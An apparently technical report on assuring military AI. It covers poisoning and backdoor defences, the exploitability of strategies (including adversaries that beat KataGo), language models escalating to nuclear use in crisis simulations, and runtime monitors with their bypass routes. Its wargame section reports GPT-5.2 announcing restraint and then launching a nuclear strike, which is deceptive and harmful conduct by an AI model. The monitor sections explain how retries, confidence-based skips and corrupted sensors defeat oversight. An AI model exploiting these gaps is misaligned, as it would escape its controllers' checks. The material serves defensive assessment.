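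Suppose 70 classifiers vote "airliner" and 30 vote "drone". Each vote that switches to "drone" cuts the lead of 40 by two, so 20 switches produce a tie. An added poisoned example can change only one vote, so adding 20 cannot change the result if "airliner" wins ties. If "drone" wins ties, the safe number is 19. The version in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives ties to the lower-numbered class, so engineers know in advance which figure applies. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because the altered version may fall into a different group. The safe number is then 10 if "airliner" wins ties, or 9 if "drone" does.

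The certificate also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned data. The defense lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a hundredth of the examples. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 added training images, but for small colour photographs they could do so against only nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers.

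At the base, an opponent who flies three drones a day past the fence would add 20 examples to the recordings within a week. The engineers could group the recordings by week, so that the certificate counts poisoned weeks instead of poisoned tracks. The certificate would still fail if all 100 classifiers started from the same downloaded base model, because a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once, a common-cause failure. For large language models, training 100 separate copies would rarely be practical.

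### What a buyer can check

The checks a buyer can run depend on their access to the model. Some vendors hand over the weights, while vendors of closed commercial models keep them and let customers send requests.

| Evidence | Developer | Buyer with the weights | Buyer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records of data origin | Yes | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the developer discloses |
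| Signature on the model | Creates it | Can check it | Cannot check it against the running model |
| Repeated training | Yes | Only with the data and code | No |
| Scans of weights and internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partition voting | Yes | Only by training new models | No |

The buyer of a closed model, like the bank's tester who can only submit applications, cannot inspect the model itself. If the vendor or someone inside it has planted a signature-based backdoor, no practical amount of testing will reveal it. The buyer can make the contract conditional on an independent auditor examining the weights, data records and training logs, though the auditor's scans would still miss some backdoors, particularly those designed to evade them. The buyer can also demand notice of every update, since each new version needs fresh approval.

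The buyer can also control what the system can do. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor an agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, and a monitor can block it then.

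## Measuring how far an opponent can exploit a strategy

An opponent who learns how a system decides can beat it without falsifying its inputs or tampering with its training, for example by using cheap drones to exhaust a base's interceptors. Counting wrong decisions misses such attacks. Game theory offers a better measure called exploitability, which is how much an opponent gains by playing the best response to a fixed strategy, compared with the value of the game.

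### A guard and two gates

Suppose the base has two gates and one guard. Each night the attacker picks a gate without seeing where the guard is, and gets through if it is unguarded. The defender posts the guard at the north gate with probability 0.7 and at the south gate with probability 0.3. An attacker who knows these probabilities always tries the south gate and gets through 70 per cent of the time. This is the attacker's best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a given opponent's strategy.

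More generally, if the defender guards the north gate with probability p, the attacker gets through with probability p at the south gate and 1 − p at the north gate. His best response succeeds with the larger of these probabilities. The defender does best with p = 0.5, which holds the attacker to 50 per cent. This is the equilibrium value of the game, the result when neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The exploitability of the 70–30 strategy is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria by machine learning, treats exploitability as the main measure of how close a strategy is to equilibrium.

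The base's records might not show this weakness. If every attacker so far has tried the north gate, the 70–30 strategy has stopped 70 per cent of them and looks better than an even split. An exploitability of zero would not make the base safe either, because half of all attacks would still succeed. Stopping more would require changing the game, for instance by hiring a second guard.

### What randomising buys and costs

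A defender who always guards the north gate has an exploitability of 0.5, because anyone who learns the rule gets in every time. If the defender instead chooses between the gates at random with equal probability, an attacker who learns the strategy gains nothing from it. Randomising is therefore attractive for a system that an opponent may capture and study, but the attacker must not be able to predict the draw. If the program computes its random numbers from a starting value stored in the captured copy, the attacker can work out where the guard will be.

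Randomising is less effective when the opponent is predictable. If attackers choose the north gate on 80 per cent of nights, always guarding it stops 80 per cent of them, while choosing evenly at random between the two gates stops only 50 per cent. The defender accepts this 30-point loss to protect against an attacker who would notice that the north gate is always guarded and switch to the other.

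The best strategy can also be hard to justify in public. Suppose the fuel store is beside the north gate, so a break-in there does three units of damage, compared with one unit at the south gate. If the guard is at the north gate with probability p, the attacker expects 3(1 − p) units of damage from attacking the north gate and p from attacking the south. These are equal when p = 0.75, and either gate then gives him 0.75 units. The defender's best strategy therefore leaves the fuel store unguarded one night in four. After a fire, an inquiry might call that negligent, although a guard who never left the fuel store would let a well-informed attacker do one unit of damage every time. Choosing the wrong probabilities can be even worse, since an even split would let the attacker expect 1.5 units from the north gate.

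Reviewers cannot reproduce a randomised decision from the input alone, so the system has to record each random draw. Guard rosters, patrol routes and radar search patterns are good candidates for randomising, but some rules should not be random, such as a ban on firing at airliners. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking that ban would far exceed the commander's limit.

### Exact answers and lower bounds in poker

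Once a strategy is fixed, finding the best response to it means optimizing only the opponent's choices. A computer can work backwards from the last moves of the game, choosing the opponent's best action at each point. In a game with hidden cards, it also has to average over the hands that the player using the fixed strategy might hold. The method is exact but has to cover the whole game.

It is possible to measure how far an opponent can exploit a strategy in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) attributes much of the progress in that game to being able to measure how far a strategy was from equilibrium. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues essentially solved the game with a program called Cepheus. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took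 more than 900 years of processor time to compute.

When poker players may bet any amount, the number of decision points can exceed 10^160, which is too many to compute exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling therefore built a simple opponent that has access to the program's strategy. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold and updates these probabilities after every bet. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody will raise again. This opponent follows the rules of poker, so on average it cannot win more than a best response would. Because the players alternate positions, the fair result is zero, and the opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

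Results are measured in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. In the 2016 computer poker championship, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the three best programs in their matches. Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent could win several big blinds per hand against the programs they tested, including two of those three. Every program they tested was therefore far more exploitable than a player who folds every hand immediately and so loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

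The championship had compared programs that were similar in design, and none was built to study a rival and exploit it. The programs treated groups of similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve, and an opponent who could tell those hands apart profited. A defence ministry that ranks AI systems by having them fight each other in simulation could also miss weaknesses that a real adversary would exploit.

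### Why a trained opponent's failure proves little

Lisý and Bowling's method relies on the structure of poker. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues instead trained an opponent to approximate a best response, using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, the estimated exploitability converged to the true value. In larger games, the opponent learned to exploit strong programs, including a version of AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself.

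If a trained opponent beats a strategy, the strategy's exploitability is at least as large as the opponent's winnings. If the opponent loses, the strategy may be sound, or the opponent may be bad at finding the flaw. Lisý and Bowling tested their method on a poker player who always calls (matches the bet) and whose true exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand. Their opponent won nothing when it could only fold or call. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could also bet, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. An assessor who saw only the first result would have reported no weakness in a very weak strategy.

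### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute a strategy's exploitability exactly. Opponents trained to exploit the best Go programs seemed likely to struggle, because those programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions per move. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies,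 but it could not read the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 20 days' work by one graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

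They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the best human level. It also won 72 per cent of 50 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days to train, or 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

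The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific flaw. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger just one move before losing the ring. A monitor that relied on KataGo's confidence would have raised the alarm too late.

Only the first attacker has to pay for training, so the threat is not limited to well-funded opponents. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's technique by studying its games, without help from a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo player on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. People had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited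 these flaws before.

### Defences that fell to new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved program, after which it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

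Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new defender. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's type of network.

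| Go program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
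| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table capture rings of stones, although the shapes differ. People find these differences minor and can defend against every version about equally well. The programs learned to defend against the versions they had seen but kept losing to new ones. To encourage variety, the researchers trained another adversary from an earlier starting point, and it found an unrelated trick. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones at a damaging moment, and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training this adversary took 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

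The arms race also shows that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively badly against the defenders they trained on, which made those defenders seem more robust, but the ninth adversary then beat every defender in the series. Another adversary, trained separately against the final defender, had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days and won only 4 per cent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Judged by that attack alone, the final defender would have looked fairly safe, yet the ninth adversary won 42 per cent of games against it even when the defender examined 16 times as many positions.

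The defences made successful attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it. They suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn what a different opponent could do. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that aim for equilibrium, which have worked in poker and in the board game Stratego. They also suggest continuing to update the defender while the attacker is still learning. At the base, this would help only against an opponent who has to practise on the live system, not against one with a captured copy.

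### Language models in simulated crises

A government deciding how to respond to a blockade doesn't have the fixed rules and agreed score of poker or Go, so nobody can calculate the value of the game or how exploitable a strategy is. Researchers instead ask language models for advice, or put them in charge of imaginary countries, and record what the models recommend or choose.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. They scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory act to 60 for a nuclear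 strike, with non-violent escalation scored at 12 and violence at 28.

All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario with no initial conflict, and their escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn. In that scenario, 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, the figure was 7 per cent. The average score is a poor measure of danger, because 30 conciliatory acts cancel out one nuclear strike. The study is also weak evidence about exploitation, because every country used the same model and none had been trained to beat the others.

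In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions were placed on a scale from surrender, below zero, to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000, with zero for a return to the starting position. The models could remember how their opponent had behaved, so they could learn to exploit it.

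Rival models did exploit GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and then did, so its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest rung in each game rose from 175 to 900. Its reputation for restraint now put its rivals at a disadvantage. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini cited this record when predicting a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign.

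That campaign became all-out nuclear war because of a rule that simulates accidents by sometimes raising an action by up to three rungs. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out nuclear war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. But at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

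The evidence for a deadline effect comes from 12 games. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If the six wins had fallen among the 12 games at random, all four games without a deadline would have been losses about 3 per cent of the time. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. Even so, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have described GPT-5.2 as reliably restrained.

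### Sensitivity to wording and repetition

An opponent may be able to influence how staff describe a crisis to a model by making public threats or letting staff intercept reports. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such descriptions affect models' answers. It put 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats.

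The average was 10 per cent when the models advised the United States and 31 per cent when they advised North Korea. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the figure by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

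The models often answered the same question differently. All five answers matched in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, and in 24 per cent some answers were nuclear and others were not. Nobody chose the models' probabilities to leave an attacker with no better option, so this randomness does not protect anyone in the way that the guard's even split does. An opponent could also exploit the variation by repeating a provocation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time and its answers are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in five tries.

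Repetition may also explain part of the gap between the two studies. In Jensen and colleagues' test, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers about escalation. In Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, nuclear use was almost universal. A 2 per cent chance at each of 31 independent decisions would produce nuclear use in 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap may come from the different models and options, or from having a rival that strikes back. A low rate on single questions therefore gives little assurance about a long crisis.

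### Whether games can tell us about real crises

These games may not show how a model would act in a real crisis, because the countries are invented, nobody dies, and the model may be imitating the Cold War literature in its training data. The rules can also push players towards escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chooses the higher rung generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' rungs, and enough territory wins the game. GPT-5.2's restraint was a losing strategy partly because of these rules. A real government might prefer a small loss of territory to any nuclear war, and would then score the same games very differently.

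Payne accepts that his scenarios are artificial. But he argues that models are already entering military analysis, that real nuclear crises are too few to study statistically, and that simulations can be useful if researchers compare them with what we know about human decisions. Rivera and colleagues are more cautious and describe their results as a proof of concept.

The objection rules out using these games to estimate the real probability of war, but it is a weaker objection to using them to test a general claim. If a developer says that a model stays restrained under pressure, a single game in which the model launches a nuclear campaign is a reason to doubt the claim, however artificial the game. The developer can reply that the game differs from real use in some important way, but would then have to name the difference and test it. Good behavior in every game is much weaker evidence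 for the claim than one such failure is against it, especially since none of these studies trained an opponent over many games to exploit a particular model, as the Go researchers did.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for the strongest opponent anyone trained against the system, the access and budget it had, and the loss it inflicted. It is not enough for developers to report that they trained an opponent and it failed. The Go results suggest several further requests. The opponent should train against the exact version that will enter service, with the same search or computing time per decision. Developers should start several opponents from different points, because those that start from a known attack tend to find variations of it. They should also report every attempt and, as in any red-team test, plot results against effort and train new opponents after each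 repair.

Engineers should measure the loss in outcomes the commander cares about, such as hostile drones that get through or interceptors wasted on decoys. Suppose a trained opponent gets 40 per cent of its drones past the base's defences. That loss matters even if nobody knows the value of the game. If the engineers can also prove that a simpler defence would never let more than 25 per cent through, the system's exploitability is at least 15 percentage points, and the commander has a good reason to prefer the simpler defence.

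For a system that advises on crises, the opponents should include people who know the rival government and can play freely, and models trained against a frozen copy of the system. The assessor should ask for games with and without deadlines, descriptions written by different people, and many repetitions of each. The government using the system, not the developer, should decide how to score the outcomes, because a scoring rule that counts every concession as a defeat will make a cautious system look exploitable and a reckless one look strong.

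## Limiting the system's actions while it runs

A commander who doubts a system is good enough to decide alone may still be able to use it if something else stops its worst decisions. In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from an unverified component to a verified fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which are usually small and simple.

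Suppose the base also has a patrol drone steered by a large neural network. A national border runs along one side of the base, and the drone must never cross it, because the neighbouring state might mistake the crossing for an attack.

### From the sensors to the motors

Sensors measure the drone's position and speed ten times a second. The network combines these readings with camera pictures and proposes a command, such as "turn left and accelerate". The monitor makes its own estimate of position and speed, and calculates whether the drone could still stop short of the border after obeying the command. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the monitor discards the command and hands control to the fallback, a simple autopilot that brakes and hovers. The network gets control back once the drone is well clear of the border.

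The monitor protects only the border, so a network that spends all night photographing an empty field will never trigger it.

### How delay uses up the room to recover

The safe set contains every state that respects the limit, which here means every position on the base's side of the border. The recoverable set is smaller, containing only the states from which the fallback can keep the drone inside the safe set. A drone that is 10 metres from the border and flying towards it at 20 metres per second is still in the safe set, but it cannot stop in time. Al-Eryani says that confusing the two sets is a common error in practice. A monitor that waits until the drone reaches the edge of the safe set will act too late.

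A drone flying at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop if the fallback brakes at a rate a. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres.

This assumes that the brakes work instantly. In practice some time t passes between the measurement and the braking, and the network is still flying the drone. Since nobody has verified the network, the engineers should assume that it spends this time accelerating towards the border at the highest rate it can, b. The drone then covers vt + bt²/2 before the brakes take hold, and reaches a speed of v + bt. Its distance d from the border must therefore satisfy

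d ≥ vt + bt²/2 + (v + bt)²/2a.

If b is also 5 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second raises the required distance from 40 to 61 metres, and a full second raises it to 85. The monitor has to intervene at that distance, so a slower monitor reduces the area the drone can patrol. If the monitor is set for a shorter delay than the real one, it will let the drone cross the boundary.

More thorough checks take longer, so the monitor can do only what time allows. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, points out that checks get only a fraction of each control cycle, because making the decision and carrying it out take up the rest. A fast loop may have time for only a few checks.

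The fallback also has to be strong enough. When Al-Eryani simulated the attacker who causes real congestion in a mobile network, the fallback handled two extra sessions per period but not five, even though the monitor detected the true load and correctly switched to the fallback. Similarly, the drone's fallback might fail in a wind stronger than its designers allowed for.

### Ways to enforce a limit

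The Simplex design, from the 1990s, is the original form of runtime assurance and works like the drone's monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the design's safety proof requires. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action. The system must also start in a set of states where the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in that set. If both requirements are met, the system stays safe at every step as long as the monitor's operating conditions hold.

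An earlier version of their design protects driverless cars. A conventional laser-based detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a maximum safe speed. If the car's neural network misses such an obstacle, the monitor brings the car to a full stop. Because stopping is the monitor's only response, the car can perform much worse even when the network is working properly. In the new version, the monitor first sends the network the constraint that its action broke, and the network can propose another action.

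A shield does the same job for a system with a finite number of states, and engineers often use one with reinforcement learning. They calculate in advance which states make failure unavoidable. Suppose the drone uses one unit of charge for every kilometre it flies or every minute it hovers, and any state with no charge away from its landing pad is forbidden. If the drone is 2 kilometres from the pad with one unit left, failure is unavoidable because every move leads to a forbidden state. Working backwards in this way rules out every state in which the drone has fewer units of charge than kilometres to the pad. The shield then blocks any move into one of those states, however much reward the network predicts for it.

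Control barrier functions suit motion that changes smoothly. Let h be the drone's distance from the border minus its stopping distance, ignoring delay, so that h is zero at the edge of the recoverable set. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant that the engineers choose. With γ at 0.5 per second and h at 100 metres, h may shrink by up to 50 metres per second, and a drone cruising at 20 can carry on. When h has fallen to 10 metres, it may shrink by only 5 metres per second, so the drone must brake at three-quarters of full strength. The allowed rate falls to zero as h does, and the drone never passes the point of no return. The filter normally chooses the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed, which makes it less disruptive than an abrupt switch.

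A cap is simpler still. The base could limit its air-defence system to four interceptors an hour, to a fixed area of sky, or to 12 hours after the commander switches it on. The hourly cap needs only a counter and a clock inside the launcher, which an opponent cannot mislead with decoys. A cap on area is easier to attack because it depends on a position that may come from satellite navigation, which an opponent can jam or fake.

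Caps work best against harm that adds up. If the base has 40 interceptors and the system can launch only four an hour, an opponent with cheap decoys needs ten hours to exhaust them instead of a few minutes. But the cap doesn't stop the first interceptor from hitting an airliner, and an opponent who knows about the cap can use it up with four decoys and then launch a real attack.

Whichever design engineers use, the monitor should not share the network's weaknesses. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's confidence in its own answer cannot replace an independent check, because it has the same blind spots as the answer. They find that nuclear, aviation and space guidance favour independent checks. However, their sources range from a proposed regulation to research papers, and their company builds systems of this kind. Zheng and colleagues likewise propose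 a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models.

### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

The best-established example of runtime assurance is a system that supervises human pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from high g-forces. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

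The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it saved two pilots within four months. In the first case, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before impact. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes how the system recovered the aircraft of a trainee who had blacked out from g-forces.

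Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an apparently earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and the laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths of this kind. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot is unlikely to have recovered without it.

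The system intervenes late by design. Air Combat Command, which equips US fighter units, requires it to activate only when it has to. Pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a monitor that kept interrupting them would tempt them to use the override that Defence Blog mentions. The designers therefore put the trigger very close to the edge of the recoverable set, which they can do only because they know the aircraft's behaviour and the terrain precisely.

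Auto GCAS also solves an unusually easy problem. It has three advantages that a monitor for the base's interceptors lacks: the terrain does not move, pulling up is nearly always the right response, and the pilot is not trying to crash.

### Learned pilots and the X-62A

The US Air Force tests learned pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that a learned agent from the US research programme Air Combat Evolution flew it on several sorties with simulated weapons against simulated adversaries. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team in the same programme trained another type of network to fly the aircraft within six months. It adds that the X-62A does not yet incorporate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.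 The flights therefore show that a network can handle the aircraft, but not how it would cope with an attack.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the limits planned for one series of experiments with neural networks on the X-62A and a Learjet. A safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and inside a geofence (a boundary that software enforces), and the team would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand. The aircraft would also have automatic collision avoidance, which the team would test with both a scripted controller and the network.

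The most detailed measurements of a monitor on the X-62A come from flights with a human at the controls, reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The monitor is a filter that continuously simulates a backup manoeuvre, usually a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin, h, along it. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight of e^(−βh), where β is a constant. With β set to 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control when h is 3, 37 per cent when h is 1, and all of it when h is zero.

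In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, pilots tried to break the filter's limits. In one test the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others it enforced a geofence, sometimes together with a minimum altitude. It also kept the commanded g-force between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured g-force exceeded these limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter.

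By the formula for failure-free trials, 14 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The pilots attacked only through the control stick, and nobody falsified the altitude or position that the filter relied on. Singletary also runs a company that develops such filters. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) successfully used a similar filter in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning.

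### When the safety argument can ignore the network

Runtime assurance is attractive mainly because it should let engineers retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is justified and shows that a common way of building monitors fails.

Suppose a monitor tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. A planner whose proposal is rejected usually tries another. If all its proposals are dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

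1 − 0.95^k.

If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. If they are not independent, the chance after 10 tries could be anything from 5 per cent, when the monitor makes the same error every time, to 50 per cent, when its errors never overlap. Repeated tries can happen without an attacker, because modern planners routinely generate many options and keep the first or best one that passes. The monitor's 5 per cent error rate applies to a single proposal, so it is misleading as a measure of the whole system.

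Wan and colleagues therefore require the monitor to certify a whole set of actions at once, and they count the certification as a failure if any action in the set is dangerous. They then consider the worst possible network, which has access to the true state of the world and the certified set. The chance that this network gets a dangerous proposal carried out is exactly the chance that the set contains a dangerous action, and retrying does not raise it.

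A practical monitor can do this by working out every state the drone could be in, given its measurements, and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the drone's distance from the border is measured to within 5 metres and its speed to within 1 metre per second. The monitor should assume that the drone is 5 metres closer and 1 metre per second faster than measured. With a half-second delay, it then has to intervene at a measured distance of 71 metres instead of 61. Better sensors would let the drone fly closer to the border before the monitor intervenes, without making it less safe.

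Over a whole mission, the chance of breaking the limit is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the monitor's range of possible states. At each step, ε is the chance that the monitor allows an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range, and Σε is the sum over all steps. η is the chance that the fallback's design-time safety proof does not hold. If the monitor relies on random sampling and ε is one in a million, ten checks a second bring Σε to 3.6 per cent in an hour. A monitor that always checks the whole range by a fixed calculation has an ε of zero, so Wan and colleagues recommend this design.

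Designers also need to set the range of possible states carefully. A model of a small drone may use 13 numbers to describe its position, orientation and motion. If each number has a 95 per cent chance of falling within the monitor's range for it, and the errors are independent, all 13 will be within their ranges only 51 per cent of the time.

It must also be impossible to bypass the monitor. A maintenance port that connects directly to the motors would bypass it, as would a software update that lets the network rewrite the monitor. A less obvious bypass is a rule that skips the check when the network outputs high confidence, since a compromised network can always do that. The pilot overrides on fighter aircraft are deliberate bypasses, so the safety argument there depends on who can use them.

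The theorem is about an idealised system, and the paper is marked as a draft. The theorem assumes a single monitor and takes the fallback and the definition of a dangerous action as given, although working these out is often the hardest part. Certifying the whole set is necessary only for keeping dangerous proposals out. A system without such a guarantee may still be safe for other reasons, but the engineers would have to show what those reasons are.

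### When an opponent corrupts the monitor's measurements

The term Γ is hard to bound if an opponent can falsify what the monitor measures. Suppose three trackers each measure the drone's distance from the border, and an opponent controls one of them. If two read 50 metres and the third reads 900, the monitor can use the reading on which two agree. With only two trackers, it could not determine which reading was false.

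If the opponent controls two trackers, four are too few. Two might read 50 metres and the other two 900, and either pair could be the false one. With five trackers, the three uncorrupted ones form a majority. Tolerating q corrupted trackers therefore requires 2q + 1 trackers in total.

Al-Eryani proves more generally that a monitor can tolerate q corrupted channels only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after removing any 2q channels. Suppose two explanations fit the same readings and each blames at most q channels. Together they blame at most 2q, so both accept the readings from the rest. If those remaining channels determine the quantity, both explanations must give the same answer. Otherwise, an attacker can make a safe state and an unsafe one produce identical readings, and no amount of computing can tell them apart. Three trackers with one corrupted meet the condition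 because removing two leaves one, which is enough, and so do five with two corrupted, because removing four also leaves one.

Real sensors often measure different things, so counting them is not enough. If a radar, a camera and a radio direction finder all give the drone's bearing but only the radar gives its distance, an attacker who corrupts the radar can hide the distance. Five satellite-navigation receivers should count as a single channel if one false transmitter can fool them all.

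A monitor can work with fewer sensors if it doesn't have to determine the system's full state. The drone's monitor, for example, needs the distance from the border but not the position along it. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate only one corrupted channel if it had to determine the load on every cell, but three if it needed only the total load. Protected sensors help even more. When he added a third counter that handsets could not falsify, the monitor could tolerate false data on all six handset channels, because the counters alone determined the state.

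He also simulated a system with too many corrupt channels. The attacker's false readings fit both a safe state and an unsafe one, and monitors differ in how they respond. In the table, the system leaves the safe set when its deviation exceeds 1.

| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one possible state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
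| Fits a single estimate to all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
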